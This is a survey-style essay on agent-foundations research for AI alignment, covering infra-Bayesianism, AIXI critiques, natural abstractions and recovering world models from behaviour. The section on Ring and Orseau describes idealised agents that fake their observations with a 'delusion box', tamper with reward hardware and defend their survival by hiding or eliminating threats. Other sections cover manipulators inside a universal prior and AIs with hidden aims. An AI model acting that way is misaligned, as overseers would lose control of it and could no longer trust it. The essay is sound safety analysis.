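Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, draws on both research targets in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). She starts from AIXI as a simple model of ideal agency and wants to keep its mathematical style, but she drops the assumption that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. She also wants hypotheses that a real computer could use.

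Kosoy objects that AIXI does best on average over a huge collection of universes, while we live in only one. She therefore wants guarantees that a learner will approach the best possible behaviour in each environment of a class. She sees human history as a hint that such guarantees exist. Evolution selected people for gathering berries and running from lions, but they turned out to be fairly good at writing code and designing rockets.

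Irreversible mistakes rule out this kind of guarantee for the class of all computable environments, as the case of the two levers showed. Kosoy points out that excluding such mistakes is not enough. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after typing a 40-bit password, and a wrong guess merely sends it back to the start. The environment takes little more than 40 bits to describe, but any agent needs about 550 billion guesses on average. So no agent can learn fast in every simple environment.

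Researchers have fast learning algorithms with good guarantees for small worlds in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. But even a world of 100 objects with two possible states each has $2^{100}$ states. The algorithms also assume that the agent can undo every mistake, and they usually have no preference for simple explanations. Kosoy is looking for a "frugal" universal prior that favours simple hypotheses and is rich enough for the real world, but contains only hypotheses for which a computer can find a good policy in reasonable time. She expects such hypotheses to describe a world built from parts, such as objects in separate places or processes on different timescales. She thinks it plausible that transformers already learn with something like this prior. She gives this research a lower priority, partly because many academics already pursue it and partly because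 a breakthrough might make AI more capable.

If an agent can use only manageable hypotheses, the true world will almost certainly not be among them. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for this situation. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she gave Filan the example of an agent that sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a pattern the agent can learn, but it has no correct hypothesis about the bits on odd days. An ordinary Bayesian agent may then fail to learn even the pattern on even days.

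For example, suppose the even bits are 1 three quarters of the time and the odd bits are always 1. One hypothesis is right about the even bits but assigns each odd bit only a 25% chance of being 1. Another wrongly models every bit as a fair coin toss. The first hypothesis has an average log-loss of 0.81 bits on each even bit and 2 on each odd bit, or 2.81 per even-odd pair, while the coin-toss hypothesis loses 2 per pair. After a hundred pairs, the evidence favours the coin-toss hypothesis by a factor of about $2^{81}$. The agent becomes almost certain that the even bits are fair coin tosses, which is false, because the coin-toss hypothesis was less wrong about the odd bits.

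A theorist could prevent this by making every hypothesis treat the odd bits as fair coin tosses, so that those bits would favour no hypothesis over another. But the agent would then be certain of something false, and it might act on that belief. Suppose it can bet on odd days, winning 1.2 points if the bit is 1 and losing 1 point if it is 0. It expects to gain 0.1 points per bet, so it bets every time. If only a third of the odd bits are 1, it loses about 0.27 points per bet on average and never changes its mind.

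An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. In this example, the set contains every distribution in which the even bits follow the pattern, whatever happens on odd days. The set is convex, meaning that it also contains every weighted average of its members. Faced with such a set $C$, the agent picks the policy with the best worst case,

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\mu \in C} V^\pi_\mu .$$

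In the worst case, every bet on an odd day loses a point, so the agent declines those bets and keeps whatever it can earn on even days. If the set contains the true world, the agent can expect at least the value it calculated. It needs to know only something true about the world, which is a much weaker requirement than having the true world as a hypothesis. The drawback is that the agent can be too cautious. Even if the odd bits were nearly always 1, it would turn down profitable bets on them unless another of its hypotheses described those bits more narrowly. If the set included a world in which every policy ended in disaster, comparing worst cases would give the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another.

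An ideal universal predictor can sometimes work without this machinery. Kosoy draws on a theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, as do Wyeth and Hutter, and it is the basis for the rescaled predictor described earlier. If the even bits followed a deterministic, computable rule, that predictor would eventually predict them correctly, even if no program could generate the odd bits. Kosoy would like to extend the theorem to versions of the predictor with limited memory, which would be closer to something a computer could run.

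Kosoy also objects that AIXI measures simplicity from the wrong point of view. Physicists call a theory simple if it has simple equations for particles or fields, but AIXI's hypotheses must predict what arrives through its own sensors. Suppose somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera. To the AI, "the laws of physics change whenever all my pixels are black" is only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics, because black pixels are easy to describe in terms of its inputs. A physicist would find a law that mentioned one particular camera contrived. Kosoy and Appel's version of the theory for embedded agents, infra-Bayesian physicalism, therefore describes the universe from outside and has the agent look for places where its own program is running. The agent should expect to see whatever the program receives there.

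She is less satisfied with earlier repairs. There are many reflective oracles, and reflective AIXI works only if all the agents in a world use the same one, as though somebody had coordinated their design. The Reflective Universal Inductor may have a similar problem, since its guarantee for worlds with other such predictors concerns agents that use the same inductor. She told Filan that Orseau and Ring's approach had problems and never really became popular. She says that most of the work on her own programme lies ahead, and the frugal prior is still a list of requirements.

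### What each side concludes

Some critics conclude from embeddedness that theories like Solomonoff's have almost nothing to offer a real agent. One argued in the comments on *Embedded World-Models*, an online version of part of Demski and Garrabrant's survey, that such theories recommend searching through all the strategies an agent could carry out and following the best, but no agent could carry out so large a search. Any averaging or preference for simplicity that a computer can manage is already part of some strategy on the list, so the ideal describes only the extra benefit of doing what no computer can. The critic compared this to saying that a strong chess player approximates the rule "consult every chess player and weight their advice by their past results", when the player isn't consulting anyone, even though the player's moves may resemble the rule's.

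A defender replied that in chess a shortened version of the full search, which looks a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning, works quite well. The critic answered that many procedures approach the same ideal if they run forever, and the ideal doesn't determine which of them do well when they have to stop early. For example, different infinite series converge to π, but the first ten terms of the best-known one, $4 - 4/3 + 4/5 - \ldots$, add up to 3.04, while ten terms of another give 3.14159.

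Another defender thought an ideal was useful because it makes assumptions explicit. An engineer who wants to track a moving depth camera can start from an exact formulation that is too slow to use, then assume that the scene changes only in certain simple ways. If the system fails, the engineer has a list of assumptions to check. AIXI has helped researchers on embedded agency in a similar way, since they can trace each of the four problems to an assumption in its definition. But this doesn't answer the critic's argument about approximation. The theorems about AIXI don't show that a particular limited agent works, so someone still has to prove or test that it does.

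Those who favour the general ideal see the recent results as evidence that it can be repaired. Meulemans and colleagues offer their idealised agents as a possible gold standard for interacting AI systems. Wyeth and Hutter think the difficulty of proving anything about the joint predictor justifies Hutter's original decision to treat actions separately. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as a foil but also find it inspiring. They feel they understand how Alexei, their example of an agent outside its environment, works, and they want to understand Emmy, who is part of hers, equally well.

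Researchers who are more interested in this world can find support in Orseau and Ring's equation, although Orseau and Ring were looking for a general definition of intelligence. The ideal agent depends on $\rho$, the rules by which the world turns one state of the agent into the next, and they say that we "greatly lack insight" into it. They give the example that our universe allows intelligent agents to last a long time, partly because those agents have skulls. That fact is irrelevant to an AIXI outside the world, but the designer of an embedded agent has to know what can destroy the agent.

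## Which target serves alignment research

A theory of agents makes an AI safe only if someone uses it to build or inspect that AI. With a good enough theory of ideal agents, someone might design an aligned AI from first principles, while a good enough theory of existing agents might let someone read a trained AI's goals and beliefs from its internals. Either theory might also clear up confusion, so that people who train AI in the usual way know what problems to expect. Even a complete account of reliable agents would not settle what an AI should want, and Soares and Fallenstein made specifying values a separate part of MIRI's agenda.

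### Four arguments for the research

Researchers argued for years, mostly on forums and in private, about how work like MIRI's would make AI safer. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) found that people seemed to disagree even about the mechanism, and distinguished four arguments.

| Argument | What the research has to produce | Main objection |
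|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insight relevant to safety | The same insight could speed up dangerous AI |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without a finished theory | Vague concepts may not help, and other safety research also clears up confusion |
| Precise specification | A theory good enough to build one aligned AI | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory, or the theory too costly to apply |
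| Prediction | A theory good enough to predict roughly what any AI will do | The same as for precise specification |

Of the four arguments for this research, incidental utility rests on the weakest claim. Wei Dai, for example, thinks decision theory helps people foresee how an AI with a flawed decision procedure could fail, but he doesn't claim that it is more useful than other safety work. The other three arguments include the claim that nobody can align a very capable AI without this research. MIRI's researchers have mostly made the deconfusion argument, and they compare current efforts to planning a trip to the Moon before anyone has invented calculus.

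Much of the disagreement is about how much can be built on a theory. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels on top of it, as economists have tried to do by explaining markets in terms of personal preferences and inflation in terms of markets. An imprecise theory works more like a useful analogy and supports only one level. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expects MIRI's theories to stay imprecise. There are several levels between a theory of rationality and the behaviour of a trained AI. If each level had an 80% chance of preserving everything that matters, a conclusion five levels up would be sound only 33% of the time.

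Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, objected in 2017 that even a precise theory may never be used in practice. He cited AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor as work very similar to MIRI's that did not seem to have been applied in real AI systems. The networks that Grau-Moya and colleagues later trained on random programs are an exception, but they were meant to improve prediction and did nothing for safety.

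### Does predicting every agent include building one?

Rice and Manheim treat prediction as a much more ambitious aim than building. They write $P(x)$ for the claim that people can satisfactorily understand and predict how an advanced AI $x$ will act. Building requires a theory for which $P(x)$ is true of at least one AI, while prediction requires it to be true of every AI, including those produced by training methods nobody understands.

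A commenter linked this paper under MacDermott's post. In his reply about chess programs, MacDermott in effect denied that $P$ means the same thing in both cases, and he seems right. Rice and Manheim's builder has to know how the AI reasons internally, well enough for a suspicious engineer to feel confident in it, while their predictor only has to know roughly what the AI will do. Being able to roughly predict every AI therefore doesn't entail knowing any one of them in the detail a builder needs.

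Wentworth, whom Rice and Manheim name as a researcher who really is pursuing prediction, has described his aim in similarly modest terms. He wants a theory that is predictive in the way statistical mechanics is. Physicists could in principle use quantum mechanics to calculate how a gas behaves, but in practice they need statistical mechanics to say much of interest. For example, heating a sealed tank of air from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure by about 10%. The same calculation works for almost any thin gas, although it doesn't give the path of a single molecule.

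Rice and Manheim's comparison still matters for safety. Someone who builds an AI can choose a design that is easy to understand, while someone who inspects other people's AIs has to deal with whatever those people trained. A theory that predicts a few things about every agent may not predict whether a particular agent will do something terrible, which is what the inspector needs to know.

### The fading hope of building an agent by hand

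Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that real success in AI would require mastering rationality well enough to build a working rationalist "out of toothpicks and rubber bands". Demski has also said he expects people to be able to build agents from the ground up at some point. In 2023, MacDermott used Yudkowsky's phrase for the most ambitious hope of normative research. He thought this hope had been abandoned because conventional AI was improving so fast that building agents from the ground up seemed likely to take too long.

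MIRI came to a similar conclusion. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reports that the institute moved away from agent foundations because it had grown increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Neither judgment implies that the project was impossible, and a shortage of time also counts against slow research on existing agents.

MacDermott thinks normative work can still help by clearing up confusion. The theoretical ideal is probably much easier to understand than agents in practice, and understanding it might provide most of the insight. He sees a wider range of uses for descriptive work. People could use a complete theory to check whether an AI is aligned, edit its goals, or point to the things they care about in its model of the world. Even a partial theory might help them guide how goals form during training, which he takes to be the aim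 of shard theory.

Some designers still start from an ideal system, but one that isn't an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system in which one component generates causal theories to explain observations and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both would ideally follow the rules of Bayesian probability exactly. The system would also distinguish between a statement being true and somebody having said it, so it would not believe a false rumour just because many people repeated it.

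This plan keeps the prediction half of AIXI, which has a strong guarantee. The bound on prediction errors holds for any universal prior, while an agent that acts on its predictions can do very badly with an unlucky choice of prior. Much work remains, though, because the designers still have to show that a system they can run comes close enough to "ideally Bayesian" on the questions that matter.

### Ideal agents that would fool themselves

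The theory of ideal agents has done better at revealing dangers than at producing designs. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau ask which of four ideal agents, all closely based on AIXI, would use a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. A real AI might do the same by reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

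An agent that seeks reward would. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to having such a box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects at each step without using one, where 1 is the maximum. Trying the box is worth at least $P$ per step, because a working box can always display a reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

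$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

The agent has to be about 67% sure of the box if it expects half the maximum reward from honest work, and about 91% sure if it expects nine tenths.

An agent that seeks a particular goal is even easier to tempt. It judges success by its observations, and in Ring and Orseau's model each step of delay halves the value of succeeding. If a single fake observation would signal success and real success would take ten steps, the agent prefers the box whenever it thinks the box has more than a 1 in 512 chance of existing. An agent that seeks correct predictions would also use the box, to replace what it observes with something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros.

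Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid using the box constantly. It wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible, and it can't learn much about the world from a display it programmed itself.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent can die. They consider a special case in which the reward-seeker must either keep its own program or become a simpleton that receives no reward. Because the box already provides the maximum reward, the reward-seeker has only its program left to protect, and the best reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent that cares only about survival. A goal-seeker might look for a safe place to use its box. Ring and Orseau suggest it could find safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

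Most of these claims rest on informal arguments, not theorems. They are still useful for safety because the failure they describe doesn't come from a lack of intelligence. A more capable agent would be better at finding the box and defending its access to it. The knowledge-seeker isn't a model for a safe AI either, since nothing in its goal concerns human welfare.

These results support studying idealised agents more than studying maximally general ones. The argument about the reward-seeker uses only the agent's probability for the delusion box and its expected reward, so it would work equally well with a narrow environment class that included worlds with such a box.

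### A prior that might contain manipulators

Paul Christiano's argument about the universal prior depends on the prior's breadth, because the prior includes short programs that simulate whole universes, whose inhabitants might deliberately skew its predictions. They could forecast accurately for a long time to preserve the weight of their hypothesis, then give a false forecast when a lot depended on it.

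The bound on prediction errors doesn't exclude this. Suppose our world's shortest program is 1,000 bits long and the manipulators' program is 900 bits. If both have predicted everything correctly so far, the manipulators' hypothesis has about $2^{100}$ times the weight of the true one. On the critical occasion, the predictor will be almost certain of the false forecast. The mistake adds about 100 bits to its cumulative log loss, well within the bound of 1,000. The manipulators' hypothesis then loses nearly all its weight, but somebody may already have acted on the forecast.

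Wyeth's complaint that the argument is needlessly complicated is somewhat persuasive, since the dogmatic priors are much simpler and already stop an agent from exploring. The argument also assumes that the manipulators' program is not much longer than ours, and no general method can calculate the length of either.

Knowledge about the actual world would reduce the danger. If the predictor mixed the universal prior with one suited to this world, and the true world started with a weight of $2^{-21}$, a 900-bit rival would start with far too little weight to matter. But someone would have to supply that knowledge, and the protection fails if the suited prior leaves out the true world. Christiano's argument is therefore a reason not to rely on the universal prior alone, and one of the better safety reasons for learning which assumptions hold in the actual world.

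### Finding the agents

Anyone who wants to inspect existing agents must first decide which systems are agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent, roughly, if it would change its policy on learning that its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that perfectly blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

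Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 90% and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3.

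Suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. The two chances swap, and the mouse starts choosing left. It would also switch if the cheese stayed put but the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way. Kenton and colleagues can infer from experiments like these that the mouse's choice is a decision and that getting the cheese is its objective. Their algorithms turn such results into a diagram of who is deciding what, which researchers can use to study an AI's incentives.

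Oddly, the definition implies that a policy that stops learning after training is generally not an agent, while the training process is. A thermostat is a similar case. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this an important insight because simple agents often get their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

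This distinction is less helpful to someone deciding whether to switch on a finished system, because a fixed policy can still do a lot of harm in pursuit of the objective that training gave it. The distinction is also harder to draw when a system can adapt during use, because it then depends on which changes people can make the system aware of.

### Natural abstractions

Kenton and colleagues' experimenter starts with a list of things to measure and change, such as the position of the cheese. Nobody has a comparable list for the inside of a large neural network. Researchers have tried treating individual neurons, or directions in the space of a network's activity, as its units of meaning, but each tends to respond to several unrelated things. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth attributes this to researchers choosing the units for convenience instead of discovering them.

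He hopes to discover them by studying natural abstractions, the concepts that many different minds would form after training or evolving in the same environment. His standard example is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their motion. If the uncertainty doubled each time, an error of one part in a billion would grow as large as the quantity being measured in about 30 collisions. Soon, even a superintelligence could predict nothing useful about the gas except what follows from its energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. An alien or an AI would therefore have reason to use the same few quantities as human physicists.

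Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have developed this idea into a theory of natural latents. A natural latent is a summary that people could estimate from many separate parts of a system and that accounts for what those parts have in common. For example, suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads in about 70% of 2,000 tosses. Someone could estimate the bias to within about three percentage points from either half of the record. Someone who already knew the exact bias would learn nothing more about the second thousand tosses from the first thousand. The bias is therefore a natural latent, unlike the result of the 40th toss.

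Wentworth wants exact definitions because approximate ones can fail badly when something searches for their weak points. Suppose a secret signal is $-1$, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a device leaks the signal's square. The correlation between the signal and the leak is zero, so an engineer who tests only for correlation will think the device is secure. But an eavesdropper can tell whether the signal was zero, which is about 0.92 bits of information. If the engineer made the mutual information zero instead, no eavesdropper could learn anything about the signal from the leak. Wentworth would like definitions of concepts such as "agent" and "value" to be equally hard to get around.

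The research in *The Plan* was meant to achieve ambitious value learning, meaning an AI that correctly learns human values and optimises for them. By 2023 Wentworth was describing a different last step, which he calls retargeting the search. People would look through a trained AI's concepts, find one that makes a good target, and write it into whatever part of the AI directs its planning.

### The five-year forecast

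In *The Plan*, Wentworth gave his approach a better than even chance of working in time. He expected research on agency and alignment to have a general roadmap and a standard set of tools by about 2026. At the least, he expected to have a workable paradigm himself, even if no one else adopted it.

The theory then advanced faster than its applications. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three or four months trying to build an image editor that would let users change natural latents inside an image-generating network. It didn't work well, and they came to regard the project as a major mistake because they had learned so little from it. By the end of 2024, Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on a paradigm, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He still thought he and Lorell had achieved far more than he would have expected in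 2020.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold, and says that he and Lorell need to find the next one but don't yet know what it will look like. Natural latents help identify which quantities should appear in a high-level law, for example, but provide little information about the law itself. With the five years almost over, the field has no agreed paradigm, and Wentworth does not claim to have a complete one. This may be partly because few people work on the subject. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates the equivalent of between one and ten people working full time.

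Commenters on the 2025 update doubted Wentworth's approach as well as his schedule. One thought he had moved too quickly from a few examples to a general theory, as Francis Bacon accused the Aristotelians of doing. Another compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas. A further worry was that concepts such as love and humour may be natural only to minds built like ours, so an AI might have no suitable concepts for people to point to.

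A more specific objection to the retargeting step uses the example of a clever person alone on an island for fifty years with plenty of supplies. The objector doubts that a small change to this person's brain could keep them working on one problem in number theory, because sooner or later they would wonder why they were doing it. Removing the tendency to ask such questions would probably also damage their ability to do mathematics, since solving a hard problem requires asking what else is worth investigating. The objector expects an AI's values to be just as diffuse as the person's.

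A defender replied that people can plan for goals they don't have almost as well as for their own, as when a vegetarian plans a good barbecue. This suggests that some of the machinery for planning is separate from a person's values and easy to redirect. The objector accepted that people can do this for ten minutes at a time but doubted that it could work for decades. If the objector is right, retargeting might be enough to get a single task done, but it would not give an AI a permanent set of values.

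### Recovering a world model from behaviour

The theorem of Richens and colleagues is a firmer result about existing agents. They proved that, in a finite, fully observed world with fixed rules, one can infer how the world works from the choices of an agent that is competent at goals up to $n$ subgoals deep, with an error that shrinks as $n$ grows. They also tested the method on agents trained on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. At every depth tested, each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, which fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

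This 2025 experiment directly tests a descriptive theory's prediction on trained systems, though its 20-state world is very far from the one in which a language model acts. Lewandowski and colleagues also trained networks that year, but to test whether agents can keep adapting in a world bigger than themselves.

The theorem mainly favours researchers who study actual-world agents, since it concerns competence in a single world and doesn't require the agent to satisfy axioms of rationality. But it also supports one part of the ideal picture, which is that AIXI plans with an explicit model of its environment. Richens and colleagues show that any agent good enough at long tasks must have learned a model of its environment, even if its designers didn't give it one. Critics therefore have less reason to dismiss AIXI's model as a feature of an unrealistic design.

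A related theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) shows that agents that can adapt to changes in their environment need to know more. Suppose a robot has noticed that a warning light and an overheated engine always appear together. While that remains true, the robot can pursue its goals without knowing which causes the other. If somebody unplugs the light, the robot has to know that the engine can still overheat. People worried about AI in unfamiliar situations therefore have a reason to study competence across environments, though the changes the theorem covers are much narrower than the range of all computable worlds.

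The method is attractive for safety mainly because it becomes more accurate as agents become more capable. People could use the recovered model to check the plans of an AI that understands its surroundings better than they do. The method is least reliable for rare events. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, and a flawless agent handles goals of depth 51, the error bound is about 0.006. That is six times the probability of the disaster, so the agent might not have learned that the disaster is possible.

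The method also leaves the agent's goals unexplained. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues infer the model from a policy and a goal, so they need an agent that competently pursues whatever goal it receives. An AI with hidden aims might not do so, and the world model inferred from its choices could then be wrong. Detecting hidden aims would require another method.

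### Agents as mirrors of the world

If competent agents must contain a model of their world, we should be able to learn a good deal about their structure from the world's structure. Alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis takes this idea further. When people interpret what they see, they reason backwards from effects to causes, for example from light hitting the eye to a newspaper article, and from the article to the events it describes. They also plan backwards, from the result they want to whatever would cause it, until they reach something they can do. Ruthenis therefore pictures an ideal agent as a pair of mirrors, one reflecting the past and the other the future.

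Taken literally, such an agent would have to be as big as the universe and would run into paradoxes when it modelled itself. Ruthenis presents real agents as approximations that take shortcuts, and he isn't sure whether this picture is a real insight or only a useful way of thinking. If the picture is right, everything a mind does is the reverse of something the environment does, and researchers can learn about minds by studying how the environment works. Ruthenis starts from an ideal agent with unlimited computation but needs facts about this world to fill in the details.

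He supports the symmetry by treating a utility function as a target probability distribution. Maximising expected utility then means minimising the cross-entropy between the outcomes and the target, and cross-entropy is also a standard measure of how well a forecast fits. One commenter pointed out that this can mislead. If the target gives 70% to one outcome and 30% to another, a good forecaster would match those probabilities, but a maximiser would make the first outcome certain, because that lowers the cross-entropy from 0.88 bits to 0.51. Inference and planning are therefore less alike than the image of two mirrors suggests.

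Another difficulty is that working backwards is often much harder than working forwards. Cryptographers rely on this to design codes that are easy to apply but extremely hard to reverse. Animals cope because they can reverse some processes well enough and avoid situations that depend on the rest, so the theory needs to explain which approximations work. When Ruthenis proposed the picture in December 2023, he expected solid intermediate results by the end of 2025. According to *natural abstraction*, a forum's index of posts on the topic, he was publishing a series on building stand-alone world models in September 2025.

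### Help for safety or help for capabilities

A theory that explains how effective agents work could also help people build more effective ones. Rice and Manheim record the general objection that research on agent designs may do net harm if it makes powerful AI arrive sooner or advances capabilities more than alignment. Wei Dai has raised this objection several times and gave it as a reason for no longer working on decision theory.

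The objection seems stronger against research on actual-world agents. DragonGod told MacDermott that descriptive research would be much more tractable than normative research "for designing systems that are effective in the real world". DragonGod meant this as praise, but it describes a gain in capabilities. Wentworth wants to test his theory by making useful products, such as better simulations of fluids, so a successful test would produce a more capable tool. For similar reasons, Kosoy gives low priority to her search for a frugal prior that a real computer could use.

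Richens and colleagues draw consequences for both capabilities and safety from one theorem. They say it removes an important reason for trying to build general agents without explicit world models, and so encourages developers to build the models in. They also say it could help people inspect agents they would otherwise not understand. The same method produces the model in both cases, so nobody could publish the safety benefit without also publishing the method that helps developers build more capable agents.

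Theories of the ideal agent can also do harm. According to Soares, Legg's thesis was one of the signs that encouraged DeepMind's founders. An uncomputable theory can attract people to a project even if it gives no method for carrying it out. Still, nobody can run AIXI, whereas an engineer could immediately use an account of which shortcuts work in this world.

The danger that a theory of agents would advance capabilities depends on what developers would do without it. They have built very capable systems by training large networks, with little help from agent foundations. If they can go on doing so, a theory might add little to capabilities while making the resulting systems much easier to check. The danger is greatest for research that would make training cheaper or agents better at long tasks, and smallest for research on failures such as the delusion box, from which developers mostly learn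 what to avoid.

### Which confusions to work on first

The debate under *We are confused about agency* was about a different choice, how to pick problems after deciding to work on agency. The essay objects to the slogan in its title and gives about 65% odds that "confused" is the wrong word, because statistics, economics, computer science and other fields already provide powerful concepts for describing agents. It recommends working on specific gaps that affect safety, such as how people could read what a powerful learning system knows, or corrigibility, which is whether a system reliably lets people correct it.

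A commenter thought this was a bad model of scientific progress. In the commenter's view, the current theory of agents, based on maximising expected utility, contains anomalies that point to a better theory. Researchers should study the clearest ones, whether or not they have any obvious use. Physicists before Einstein who worked only on their most practical problems could have missed the clue that led to a new account of space and time.

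The essay's author replied that expected utility works quite well for ideal agents, and that there may be no elegant theory of limited ones to discover. Limited agents may need different models for different purposes. The author also considers AI safety an engineering problem, more like landing on the Moon than inventing relativity. Another participant thought the Moon comparison showed the opposite, because safety research had reached only about the stage of the rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived long before anyone flew to space. They added that a theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal ones as the limits are relaxed. The author agreed that such a theory would have to meet this condition, but said that this gives no reason to think one exists.

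The two rules favour different research. Wentworth's market has no utility function, yet nobody can drain it of money. This is a very clear failure of the present theory, but its bearing on whether an AI will obey its operators isn't obvious. Corrigibility is obviously relevant, but nobody has a similarly clear failure to start from. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker satisfies both rules, because a standard definition of an ideal agent produces behaviour that is dangerous and that its designers would never want.

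Another rule, from Wentworth's *The Plan − 2023 Version*, is to look for subproblems that would be bottlenecks for many different plans, since these are also likely to be bottlenecks for the plan that people end up following. He suggests that someone who wanted to invent a solid-state amplifier in 1940 should have worked on making prototypes quickly and measuring what happened inside them, because almost any successful design would have needed both. This rule suits a field that can't predict which kind of AI it will face, but it works only if researchers can recognise a shared bottleneck in advance. Wentworth is confident that abstraction is one. His critics doubt it, and he and Lorell learned very little from the image editor, which was supposed to provide some evidence.
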